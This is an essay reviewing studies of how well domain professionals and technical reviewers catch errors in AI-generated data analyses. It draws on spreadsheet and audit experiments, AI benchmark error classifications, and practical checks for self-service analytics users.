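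Evidence from medicine also suggests that omissions aren't uniquely difficult for people to catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty replies unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the AI's drafts safe.

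Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. With only four faulty replies, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment is at least as hard to reconcile with Virk and Liu's explanation, because these doctors were reading plain English about their own subject, with no statistics, and still missed most of the errors. However, checking routine messages is a different job from reviewing a data analysis, and a doctor with 18 messages to answer may be hurrying.

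AI reviewers seem to be especially bad at noticing omissions, which is consistent with Litvak's results for psychology papers. Fox and colleagues gave AI models a doctor's conversation with a patient and a note about it, and tested whether they rated a faulty note lower than an otherwise identical correct one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered information, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. Asking a second AI whether an analysis has left anything out is therefore a poor substitute for asking a person who knows the field.

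The models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The list of facts lets the models find omissions by comparing two texts, much as the list of columns did for Ma and colleagues' participants.

Professionals overlook a lot even with the complete source in front of them. *CARE* (2026) describes a study in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original documents and highlighted important sentences that the AI had left out. For some documents, software also flagged likely omissions. The clinicians independently highlighted 52.2% of the sentences it flagged, although some of the flags may have been wrong. All three highlighted more of the true omissions when they had the software, but the average gain of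 9.9 percentage points could be due to chance.

A manager reading an AI analysis of sales peaks has no source that mentions the holidays, and the 27 weeks of data are too short to show a seasonal pattern repeating from one year to the next. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the AI was supposed to do. This is probably true when the omission is a court decision the reader has never heard of, but it's too pessimistic about sales peaks, because a manager who asks "did it consider Christmas?" can find the omission without analysing anything. However, it is hard to think of that question while reading a fluent explanation about something else.

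### Knowing marketing and knowing the company's own figures

Virk and Liu's participants knew marketing in general, but the company was fictional, so they had no memory of its campaigns and could judge its sales figures only as roughly as the outsider in the subscription example.

Local knowledge might also help people notice omissions. A manager who spent November preparing a Black Friday promotion would probably wonder why an explanation of the November sales peak doesn't mention it. Someone who has never worked at the company would see only a high number in week 21. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work, which seems likely, but how many more is unknown. Familiarity could also make some people less careful, as it may have done with the doctors and their messages.

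A lack of inside knowledge doesn't excuse every miss. One analysis proposed increasing sales by changing how often people saw a competitor's online advertisements, which the company doesn't control. People can see that problem without inside knowledge. The same is true of the price flaw, which half of the participants missed.

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI analyses of a company's data and then shown the analyses to its managers. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), a study of health research, comes closer to ordinary work but has other limits. Reviewers assessed analyses by several AI systems. For two of the systems, they raised 12 flags for faulty logic, 11 for statistical errors and 8 for invented images, data or results. One reviewer objected that a system had run 159 statistical tests at the usual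 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects were real, about eight of those tests would still look significant by chance.

Those reviewers evidently knew statistics, so the study provides little evidence about domain professionals without technical training. It is also unknown how many errors the analyses contained, so the reviewers' flags can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The flags do show that people with both domain and statistical knowledge can find serious faults in realistic AI work.

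Virk and Liu's results would be easier to interpret if data scientists had reviewed the same eight explanations, just as BCG had data scientists do the same tasks as its consultants. Only five of ten people noticed the price flaw, but without that comparison we can't tell whether technical reviewers would do much better with a page of text and no code. Data scientists might have been quicker to notice that the AI ignored the delayed effect of advertising, but might have missed the holiday flaw just as often.

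## What happened when both kinds of expertise were tested in the same experiment?

No published experiment seems to have compared reviewers with only domain knowledge, only technical skill, both or neither on the same AI analyses. The closest experiments date from 1993 to 2002 and concern spreadsheets and accounting work of the kind people produce.

### Accountants and spreadsheet experts

*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) came nearest to this design. Thirty certified public accountants and 30 MBA students searched six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. Some errors concerned accounting and others were in formulas. The study compared accountants with non-accountants to test domain knowledge, and spreadsheet experts with novices to test technical skill.

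Although the errors were simple and conspicuous, participants found only about 55% of them on average. *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) reports that nobody found them all. Accountants found more of the accounting errors than non-accountants. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors overall and took the least time.

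A reviewer can miss an error by never looking at it properly, or by looking at it and not knowing that it is wrong. Expertise is most useful in the second case, which would explain why it helps with one kind of error and not the other. Suppose a spreadsheet's total leaves out the last row of expenses. Almost anyone who looks closely at the formula can see the mistake. But suppose the spreadsheet counts the full price of a delivery van as an expense in the year of purchase. Accounting rules generally spread that cost over the years the firm uses the van, but someone who has never learned this could study the row closely and find nothing wrong.

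The result for spreadsheet experts is also less certain than it sounds, because the experiment was small. Suppose the spreadsheets contained six formula errors, half the participants were experts, and everyone had a 55% chance of noticing each error. Chance alone would often produce a gap of several percentage points between experts and non-experts, and a gap of more than ten points in about one experiment in twenty. Differences in individual ability would make the results noisier. The experts could therefore have had a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. In a later online survey by Purser and Chadwick, experienced spreadsheet users detected a much higher percentage of errors than novices.

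It is similarly uncertain whether experts make fewer errors in the first place. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports an experiment in which Panko and Sprague asked students to build a simple spreadsheet. Of the 17 MBA students with considerable experience building spreadsheets, 24% made at least one error, compared with 35% of the 26 with little or no experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large benefit of experience.

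Galletta and colleagues write in their 1993 paper that both kinds of expertise contributed to the "error-finding rate", which is puzzling because spreadsheet experts found no more formula errors. If "rate" means errors found per minute, the experts' speed could explain this. Someone who finds six errors in 30 minutes has a rate of 0.20 per minute, and someone who takes 40 minutes to find them has a rate of 0.15. Alternatively, people who were comfortable with the software may have had more attention to spare for the accounting. A manager without technical skill could make up for it by taking more time if the first explanation is right, but extra time might not be enough if the second is.

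The accountants' advantage over the students may have come from practice in checking figures as well as from knowledge of accounting, since many of the accountants probably checked other people's figures for a living. But that practice would presumably have helped with formula errors too.

### Access to the formulas made no clear difference

Many AI tools let users open the code behind an answer, but a follow-up experiment suggests that this alone may not help much. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 MBA students to find eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups saw it on paper or on a screen, with or without its formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

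Participants again found only about half of the errors. Those who could refer to the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Participants with a printed spreadsheet found more errors than those with only a screen, but took longer.

A one-page spreadsheet is short enough for a reader to check many of its sums without seeing the formulas. Suppose the subscription firm's spreadsheet lists 24,000 customers who pay 25 euros and 16,000 who pay 37.50 euros. Each group brings in 600,000 euros, so a total of 600,000 must be wrong. If an AI system calculates the total from 40,000 separate payments and returns only the answer, the manager has no figures to check it against. The 1996 result therefore gives a company little reason to hide the code of a long AI analysis from its reviewers.

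In an exploratory analysis, the group that saw formulas printed under the results seemed to mark fewer correct items as errors, perhaps because someone who doubts a figure can quickly check its formula and dismiss the suspicion. This result needs confirmation because the experiment was not designed to test it, but access to code could reduce false alarms even if it leaves the detection rate unchanged.

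Panko is much less willing to rely on the numbers alone. He calls checking whether results look reasonable a "whiskey cure", after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. He still recommends doing it because it takes little effort, but says nobody should stop there. At the time, he considered cell-by-cell inspection of a spreadsheet the only proven method.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish having the formulas from reading every one of them. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and Panko tried to prevent them from rushing. Even so, students working alone found only 63% of the errors. The figure was roughly 50% in the 1996 experiment, but the spreadsheets and students differed, so the careful procedure may not explain the gap.

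### Auditors did badly outside their own industry

Audit firms often have a senior, usually an auditor with a few years of experience, check work before a more experienced manager reviews it. *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) tested how well auditors in these two roles find errors, both within the industry they specialise in and outside it.

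Within their specialisation, audit seniors found more mechanical errors and audit managers found more conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a mistake in carrying out the work, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. A conceptual error is a mistake in reasoning, such as drawing a conclusion that the evidence can't support. Each group caught errors that the other missed. Outside their specialisation, the auditors were not effective at finding errors.

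Industry knowledge understandably helps with conceptual errors, since an auditor who usually works with hospitals may not know which of a bank's loans should cause concern. It is less obvious why the same auditor would have trouble with mechanical errors. Perhaps unfamiliar material takes so much effort to understand that people have little attention left for routine checks. Or perhaps an insider notices a wrong total because the figure looks odd, as the subscription firm's manager noticed the doubled revenue. In either case, domain knowledge would help people find some procedure errors as well as definition errors.

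Comparing audit seniors with audit managers doesn't help much to separate domain knowledge from technical skill, since managers usually have more experience of both. The comparison between industries is more relevant because it changes the subject matter while the auditors' general training stays much the same. It suggests that skill in checking doesn't carry over well to an unfamiliar subject. However, Owhoso and colleagues tested only auditors. They had no group that knew the industry but had never learned to audit, such as bank employees. Such a group would be closer to the company managers who now query data through an AI.

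### Two reviewers working apart can find more than a team

Owhoso and colleagues also compared nominal teams with real ones. In a nominal team, a senior and a manager review the work separately, and the researchers count an error as found if either of them lists it. In a real team, the two take part in the same review, so each can influence the other.

Suppose the work contains ten mechanical errors. The senior finds six alone, and the manager finds four alone, including two that the senior missed. As a nominal team, they have found eight. If the same two people would find only seven when working together, collaborating makes them miss one more error. The nominal team is a useful benchmark because it shows what two people can find without influencing each other. A real team could do better if one member's remark led the other to an error that neither would have found alone, or worse if each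 left some of the checking to the other.

Nominal teams were better than real teams at finding mechanical errors, whether or not the auditors were working within their specialisation. They were better at finding conceptual errors only when the auditors were working outside it. Managers may have assumed that the seniors had already checked the routine details, although the comparison alone can't establish the cause.

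The same could happen if a manager receives an AI analysis that a data engineer has already approved. The manager may assume that the engineer checked the joins, while the engineer assumes that the manager will check the definition of "customer".

Panko's students avoided part of this problem by inspecting the spreadsheet alone before meeting in groups of three. The groups caught 83% of the errors, but no group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone. How much another reviewer adds therefore depends on whether the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

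### Experience with the particular kind of decision

Another experiment separated broad experience in a field from experience with a particular kind of problem. In *The Effects of Domain Experience and Task Presentation Format on Accountants' Information Relevance Assurance*, Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001) asked 110 accountants to advise a client on whether to close a store in a condemned shopping mall at the end of the current year or the next.

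A complete answer included six opportunity costs, which are gains the client would give up by waiting. For example, if she could sell the store's fixtures now for $50,000 and earn 8% a year on the money, delaying the sale by a year would cost her $4,000. She would never get a bill for that amount, so an accountant who works only from past accounts will probably leave it out. The accountants were building an analysis, not reviewing one, but the experiment shows who thinks of unrecorded items.

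Some participants had worked mainly in public accounting, which consists largely of auditing past results. Others had worked mainly in management accounting, which involves budgets, forecasts and plans for a single company. More experience of either kind made accountants more likely to choose the right approach, which was to analyze future cash flows. But among the 76 who chose it, only experience in management accounting helped them identify more of the costs.

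| Fields with at least five years' experience | People | Average number of costs identified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17 | 2.71 |
| Public accounting only | 21 | 2.90 |
| Management accounting only | 23 | 3.87 |
| Both | 15 | 3.20 |

People with long experience in both fields did worse than those with long experience only in management accounting, but the groups are so small that this could be chance. Participants also chose their own careers, so those in management accounting may have differed in other ways.

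Missing textbook knowledge doesn't explain most of the omissions. The accountants correctly answered an average of 5.1 out of six test questions about opportunity costs, but all 110 identified an average of only 2.65 of the six costs in the client's case. They knew the concept but often failed to apply it, much as the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study failed to think of the holidays.

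If reviewing works in a similar way, a general business background may be enough to see that an AI analysis uses the wrong approach, but a reviewer may need experience with that particular kind of decision to notice what the analysis leaves out. All the participants were accountants, so the experiment can't show whether coding or statistical skill would have helped as much.

The form of the data also had a large effect on how participants analyzed it. The researchers randomly gave them the store's past results as either earnings or cash flows, and participants could convert one into the other. Of the 57 who received cash flows, 50 based their analysis on future cash flows, compared with 26 of the 53 who received earnings. Even professionals tended to adopt the framework that came with the material, which is a concern when an AI system chooses the framework and writes a fluent explanation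 of it.

### How far do these results apply to AI analyses?

The experiment with Greek teachers by Goulas and colleagues suggests that labeling work as AI-generated has a limited effect on how people review it. Differences in the work itself are probably a bigger obstacle to applying the older results.

The spreadsheets in both of Galletta's experiments were small, and participants knew that they were looking for errors. Real spreadsheets were much larger even then. Panko cites a 1995 survey in which 72 spreadsheet builders each described one of their models, and the models averaged 6,000 cells. An AI analysis can involve long code and several intermediate tables, and it may contain one error or none. People who miss half of the errors on a single page may well miss more when the work is longer and errors are rarer.

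People reviewing an AI's work may have one advantage over people checking their own spreadsheets. In Panko's 1996 experiment, information systems students used spreadsheets to work out what to charge for building a wall. Of the 19 who made an error and then tried to correct their own spreadsheet, only three succeeded. Panko suspected that whatever led them to make the mistake also kept them from seeing it. Someone reviewing an AI's code didn't go through the reasoning that produced it, so they may notice its errors more easily. They lose this advantage if the error comes from their own request.

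The students' most common error also shows that correctly written formulas can give a wrong answer. Eleven students forgot that each building crew had two people. If the rest of the calculation is right, this lowers the price of a brick wall from $1,373 to $998. A spreadsheet expert might see nothing wrong, because the formulas work for one worker, but someone who builds walls for a living would probably notice the low price.

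The errors also differ in kind. Panko reports that reviewers found close to 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but a much smaller share of logic errors, errors in long formulas and omissions. An AI system that writes code is unlikely to make pointing errors, such as selecting the wrong cell. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classifies the errors that AI systems made when tested on scientific data analysis. As models improved, they misread the task and picked the wrong variables less often, but they continued to use unsuitable methods and misjudge how variables were related. The remaining errors therefore seem closer to the kinds that spreadsheet reviewers had difficulty finding.

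Catching some of these errors may require both kinds of expertise in one person. In the biology tasks, models used the wrong method in 29.8% of the cases where this type of error was possible. They typically identified the relevant biological entities but used a generic statistical procedure where the problem needed one specific to biology. A statistician might see nothing wrong with the procedure, and a biologist with no statistical training might not realise that the AI had chosen between methods. A need for combined expertise would be consistent with the 1993 finding that people with both kinds did best, although nobody tested human reviewers on these biology analyses.

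AI systems may also be less consistent than the people whose work reviewers are used to checking. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading AI model with human experts on a data analysis task that required code. The experts did better on average, and their results varied less. If a colleague's work has been sound for months, a reviewer can reasonably check it less closely, but when a system's results vary more, a run of good answers is weaker evidence about the next one. The comparison covered only one task, and a newer model might be more consistent.

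Of the older findings, the accountants' advantage on accounting errors seems the most likely to apply to AI analyses, because people can't recognise when a rule they don't know has been broken, whether by a person or a machine. The spreadsheet experts' lack of advantage is much less likely to apply. The errors in that experiment were simple enough for novices to recognise once they looked, but many procedure errors in AI code are harder to recognise. The subscription firm's faulty student filter, for example, would look correct to a novice however often they read it.

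## How does the mix of errors that AI systems make change the answer?

If a company's AI system mostly miscounts customers, as in error B, a manager who knows the business may catch more of its mistakes than a programmer would, but the programmer may catch more if the system mostly duplicates rows or misuses statistical tests. Which kind of knowledge is more useful depends on how often the system makes each kind of error.

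A reviewer's overall detection rate R is a weighted average. If a share s of the errors are of one kind, and the reviewer finds a share r of that kind, then

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

with one term for each kind of error.

### Where two reviewers tie

No experiment has measured all the rates this formula needs, so the following ones are invented.

| Reviewer | Definition errors found | Procedure errors found |
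|---|---|---|
| Domain reviewer | 60% | 20% |
| Technical reviewer | 25% | 55% |

If a share s of the errors are definition errors and the rest are procedure errors, the domain reviewer finds 0.20 + 0.40s of all errors and the technical reviewer finds 0.55 − 0.30s. Each finds 40% when s is 0.5. If only 30% are definition errors, the technical reviewer leads by 46% to 32%. If 70% are definition errors, the domain reviewer leads by 48% to 34%.

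The tie point equals the technical reviewer's lead on procedure errors divided by the sum of both reviewers' leads, here 35 / (35 + 35), or 50% definition errors. If the domain reviewer led by only 10 points on definition errors, the tie point would rise to 35 / 45, or 78%. In the 1993 spreadsheet experiment, accountants caught more of the accounting errors, and spreadsheet experts had no lead on formula errors. Taken literally, that result puts the tie point at zero, so accountants would catch more errors overall in any mix that included accounting errors.

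Omissions add a third term to the calculation. Suppose 30% of the errors are definition errors, 50% are procedure errors and 20% are omissions, and the domain reviewer finds 30% of the omissions while the technical reviewer finds 10%. The technical reviewer would then find 37% of all errors and the domain reviewer 34%, a narrower gap than the 44% and 35% they would find if the system made no omissions.

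### What a pair of reviewers can find

A pair of reviewers misses an error only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the domain and technical reviewers together miss 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of definition errors and 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of procedure errors. They therefore find 70% of definition errors and 64% of procedure errors, or 67% of all errors when the two types are equally common.

Assuming that the two reviewers miss errors independently overstates their joint detection rate, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the definition errors leave obvious traces and half leave faint ones. The domain reviewer finds all of the obvious errors and 20% of the faint ones, so the average is still 60%. The technical reviewer finds 45% of the obvious errors and 5% of the faint ones, so the average is still 25%. Together they find all of the obvious errors but only 24% of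 the faint ones, so their joint rate is 62% instead of the 70% expected under independence.

In the worst case, the weaker reviewer on each kind of error finds nothing that the stronger one missed. The pair then finds 60% of definition errors and 55% of procedure errors, or 57.5% of all errors when the two kinds are equally common. That is still far more than the 40% either reviewer finds alone, because each is better at finding the kind of error the other tends to miss.

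Two domain reviewers who miss errors independently would find 84% of definition errors but only 36% of procedure errors, an average of 60%. Adding a second domain reviewer therefore helps more than adding a technical one only if more than two thirds of the errors are definition errors. Any second reviewer also adds false alarms, and these figures are based on reviewers working separately, which real audit teams did not do.

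### What errors do current systems make?

Several studies have classified AI systems' errors. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 questions that each required data from several databases. The best agent answered 57% correctly. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write SQL for business questions from areas such as finance, treasury and human resources, and classified 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max. *VADE* (2026) examined systems including Claude Opus 5 on professional tasks such as earnings analysis and financial modelling. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch.

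None of them used the categories in the formula. The table sorts theirs by the nearest match.

| Study | Nearest to definition errors | Nearest to procedure errors | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Shankar and colleagues | Wrong data source, 11% | Faulty implementation, 57% | Wrong plan, 31% |
| Liao and colleagues | Wrong scope, 14% | Wrong aggregation, 10% | Wrong filter, 55%; other, 21% |
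| *VADE*, Claude Opus 5 | Scope or period, 35%; professional concept, 21% | Computation or units, 29% | Fact or inference, 84% |
| Poeltl and colleagues, frontier agents | Misreading or poor judgement, 85% | Building or delivery, 13% | – |

The figures for Claude Opus 5 add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail several checks.

The range is too wide to say which reviewer would do better, and even the first row alone can support either answer. If wrong plans count as definition errors, then at the invented rates the technical reviewer finds 42% of the errors and the domain reviewer finds 37%. But GPT-5 assigned those labels. When the researchers repeated the labeling with GPT-5.4, faulty implementation fell to 44% of the errors and wrong plans rose to 42%, which puts the domain reviewer ahead by 42% to 38%. If wrong plans count as procedure errors instead, the technical reviewer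 finds about twice as many errors as the domain reviewer under either set of labels.

A wrong plan can reasonably be classed as either a procedure error or a definition error. One agent averaged the average ratings of individual books when it should have averaged all the reviews directly. This is a procedure error if the question makes clear which average is wanted, and a definition error if the right average depends on what the person asking meant by "average rating".

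Wrong filters are just as mixed. In Liao and colleagues' study, they include conditions that the model left out, added needlessly or applied to the wrong column. A model might leave out a condition because it lacks information about a business rule, or because it has that information and fails to apply it. *DRL* (2026) puts 254 of GPT-4o's 471 failures in a single category that covers both wrong filters and wrong joins. The count was 310 before the researchers corrected a fault in their testing software.

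Benchmark designers also influence the mix of errors through the questions they choose. Ma, Shankar and colleagues reworded ambiguous questions until the intended answer was clear, and gave the agents hints that included definitions from the field. This left little room for definition errors. By contrast, 96% of Liao and colleagues' questions require knowledge found in neither the question nor the database description. A company whose staff ask short questions about a poorly documented database is probably closer to the second case.

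Omissions hardly appear in these classifications, although some, such as a missing filter, are counted under other categories. Forgetting the holidays matters most in open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?", which Ma, Shankar and colleagues excluded because they have no single correct answer.

Counting errors only in wrong answers also misses errors that leave the answer right. For *BuySideFlow*, experts audited 900 runs of investment research tasks by nine combinations of model and software, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 380 runs that gave an acceptable result, 193 broke the rules about which historical information to use. An example is basing a December investment decision on an annual report published the following March. The audit did not establish how often these errors would change the answer on other data, but a plausibility check can't find an error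 that leaves the figure unchanged.

An investment professional knows that the report wasn't available in December. But to see that the program used it, someone has to notice that the code selects reports by the end of the period they cover instead of by their publication date. Catching the error takes both kinds of knowledge, and splitting errors into two columns hides that.

The mix of errors also changes with the task. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, models chose or applied the wrong method in 37.7% of the prediction tasks where that error was possible, but in only 13.4% of the tasks that asked for a description of the data. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) reports that the kinds of failure also vary widely between business areas, with model-building errors especially common in work on loans. A firm might therefore do better to have a manager review its sales counts and a statistician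 review its forecasts.

### How large are the errors?

The reviewers' detection rates also depend on the size of the errors, because a rough expectation of how large a result should be reveals only large errors. In June 2026, Perrett and colleagues measured the size of a leading model's errors and how much its results varied between attempts.

Perrett and colleagues reused a 2016 competition in which nine teams of PhD-level statisticians each wrote a script to analyse 7,700 datasets. Each script had to estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it, although the treatment was not randomly assigned. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions twenty times and ran the twenty scripts it wrote.

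| Scripts | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Did not run |
| 5 | Produced extreme errors |
| 4 | Less extreme, but notably worse than the human entries |
| 8 | Estimates about as good as those of mid-ranking human entries |

The researchers calculated each script's root mean squared error in standard deviations of the outcome. In the social sciences, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. The five extreme scripts had errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. Among the human entries, the standard deviation of this measure was only 0.029.

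A plausibility check might not expose the faulty script every time, even though anyone would reject an effect of 219 billion standard deviations. The script's value is based on squared errors, so a few huge errors can dominate it. One dataset with an error of about 8.8 trillion standard deviations could give a script a value of 100 billion, even if its other 7,699 estimates were perfect. The worst script's average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, was only about 2.6 billion. A gap this large between the two measures could come from a few wild results among many ordinary ones, or from large errors in opposite directions. In the first case, a manager with a single dataset would probably see a believable number from a script with a serious fault.

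All the extreme scripts used weighting, which counts some people more heavily than others to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. Codex coded the method from scratch each time and made mistakes such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. The eight better scripts used an existing software package for a different method, but their 95% uncertainty intervals still contained the true effect less often than those of most human entries. A manager who knows roughly how large an effect to expect would have no reason to question those intervals.

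These are procedure errors, and the instructions had already fixed what to estimate, so the study provides little evidence about the mix of errors AI systems make. It also covers only one task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Still, the same model, given the same instructions, produced both large and subtle errors. Three scripts crashed, which would have alerted any user, and five gave absurd results on at least some data. The other twelve had at most subtler faults that few domain professionals could find.

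### Will better models leave mainly definition errors?

Better programming doesn't stop an AI system from counting free trials as customers when the firm excludes them. As models get better at programming, such definition errors seem likely to make up more of the errors that remain, so domain knowledge should become more valuable to a reviewer.

The strongest support comes from Poeltl and colleagues. Among weaker agents, 52% of the faulty attempts came from misreading or poor judgement and 47% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Among frontier agents, the figures were 85% and 13%. If all the misreading and poor judgement counts as definition errors, then under the invented rates this shift turns a near tie into a 55% to 29% lead for the domain reviewer.

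That classification is generous. In one of their examples, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budgeted gross profit that excluded it. An accountant would be well placed to notice this. In another, the agent paid employees on a two-week pay schedule a full month's salary twice a month, which any attentive reader of the instructions could catch.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, offer more support from a test of database queries. They examined 30 questions that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all got wrong. Choosing the wrong table or column contributed to 57% of these failures, and a wrong or missing filter to 47%. Sometimes the request hadn't fully specified the filter. In another sample, of questions that at least one of the three models got right, the most common errors were in query logic, such as adding up at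 the wrong level. This suggests that the best models can avoid many logic errors but still make mistakes when they haven't been given the relevant facts about the database.

Seven of the 30 shared failures were at least partly due to the benchmark's own answer, for instance because it relied on a condition that the request didn't mention. That is a defect in a benchmark, but managers often leave out such conditions too, for example by forgetting to mention that trial users don't count.

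Two other findings fit the claim. Xu and colleagues found that models often don't state which interpretation they used, even when they can compute each one. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) found that a smaller model with a written guide to the company's data consistently did better than a larger model without one. But the guide specified the correct joins as well as the meaning of terms, so it would have prevented procedure errors too.

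The evidence against the claim is about as strong. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, the errors of better models shifted from wrong variables towards procedure errors, and GPT-5.4's most common fault was using an unsuitable method or applying a method badly. *ProSPy* (2026) reports a similar difference between two models working on company databases. DeepSeek V3.2 failed most often at fetching the right data, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed most often at the Python analysis that followed. Some of those analysis failures were crashes that a user would notice.

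Part of the shift in the scientific benchmark may come from how the researchers counted errors, because they recorded only the first one in each answer. Suppose a weak model picks the wrong variable and then the wrong method, while a better model picks the right variable but the same wrong method. The researchers would record a variable error for the weak model and a method error for the better one, so method errors would seem to have increased even though both models made the same one.

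Liao and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much missing definitions matter. They had experts and Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, write SQL for 212 of their questions with and without the company's rules. The experts got 71 right without the rules and 178 with a short list of the relevant ones, while the agent went from 13 to 43. The rules eliminated about three quarters of the experts' failures but only 15% of the agent's, so missing definitions were not the agent's main problem. Some of its remaining failures may still have been definition errors, because an agent can have the right rule and misunderstand it.

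These results can't settle the claim because they come from different tasks, and most compare strong models with weak ones rather than comparing successive versions of one model. A fair test would give several generations of one model the same business questions, some with the firm's definitions and some without, and count every error in each answer. It could use the error categories in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), based on work at a large online marketplace, which separate misinterpreted questions and wrong data sources from faulty methods.

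Even if definition errors become a larger share of all errors, managers won't necessarily find more of them. Suppose a weak system makes 60 errors in 100 analyses, half of them definition errors, and a better one makes 20, of which 16 are definition errors. The share of definition errors rises from 50% to 80% while their number falls from 30 to 16. At the invented rate of 60%, the domain reviewer would find 18 definition errors from the weak system and about 10 from the better one. The manager would still miss about six of the better system's definition errors, and its 80 correct answers would give them little reason to keep checking.

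## What should self-service analytics users and their employers do with these results?

The typical self-service user is like the subscription firm's manager, who knows the business but can't read the query and has no analyst to ask. In *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, Peng and Zhao (2026) describe such users at Anthropic, where staff ask an AI agent questions in the company chat. The agent may return only one or two numbers, without the trend lines and related figures of a dashboard. Peng and Zhao warn that people who don't regularly look at that data are likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Talk Less, Verify More*, Sun, Cai and Kok (2026) raise the same concern about chat-based business analytics in general, because users have to check the results themselves and may lack the expertise to spot subtle errors.

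Such a user will probably catch the doubled payments in error A but miss the trial users in error B, and can't catch error C without statistical training. They could miss even error A, since half of the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed a flaw that took only attentive reading to find.

### Four checks that need no code

The manager can start by writing down, before asking, the range they expect for the result and for the numbers behind it, for example "22 to 38 euros, from 36,000 to 44,000 customers". The range for revenue per customer exposes error A, and the range for the customer count exposes error B if the manager asks for that count.

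Experiments on related tasks give this check some support. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, found that people drew fewer false conclusions from charts if they first recorded what they believed. That study tested whether people saw patterns that weren't there, not whether they noticed a faulty calculation. Ballou's dissertation on audit review found that a memory aid made reviewers who specialised in financial services less likely to accept a client's mistaken assurance that nothing was wrong, but an instruction to write review notes made them more likely to accept it. A short list of things that often go wrong at the firm, such as trials, refunds and yearly plans, may therefore help the manager more than a form with space for comments.

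People may also stop checking too early when a figure falls inside the range. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people use explanations of AI predictions, participants were less motivated to look at an explanation when the prediction matched their expectations, and some looked only at the prediction. But users of the data analysis tool described in *XNLI* (2023) consulted its explanations for 125 of 149 expected results (84%) and 79 of 95 unexpected ones (83%). They were trying out a tool built around explanations, so they were probably more curious than a manager who is short on time.

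Next, the manager can compare the AI's answer with a figure the firm already trusts, preferably by asking the same question about an earlier month. If the finance department's report gives 30 euros for March and the AI system gives 24, the two figures come from different methods. The manager would accept 24 euros as a forecast for an unknown month, but not for a month whose result is known, so the check exposes error B as well as error A. It fails if the finance report contains the same mistake, or if something has changed since March, such as the introduction of a yearly plan. No experiment on AI analyses seems to have tested this check. It may also be uncommon, as only two of the 18 data visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026) mentioned checking AI output against trusted outside sources, while eight looked for visible errors.

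The manager can also ask which definition and which rows the system used. Anyone who knows the firm's rule can spot error B from the answer to "Who counted as a customer, and whom did you leave out?" It also helps to ask "What else could my question have meant?", because models often don't mention that they chose between interpretations. The answer may also reveal a default that the manager never saw. Xu and colleagues at OpenAI explain that when the company's internal agent asks for clarification and gets no reply, it assumes a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about growth. There is evidence that models describe their chosen definitions accurately when they state them, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors managers catch by asking.

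Finally, the manager can recount a small slice of the data by hand. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for this. For each of 240 questions, the researchers had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, write several candidate queries. Their software then built a tiny database on which the candidates gave different answers. Eleven people who couldn't program used the question and the tiny tables to choose the right answer, and their choices showed which queries were wrong.

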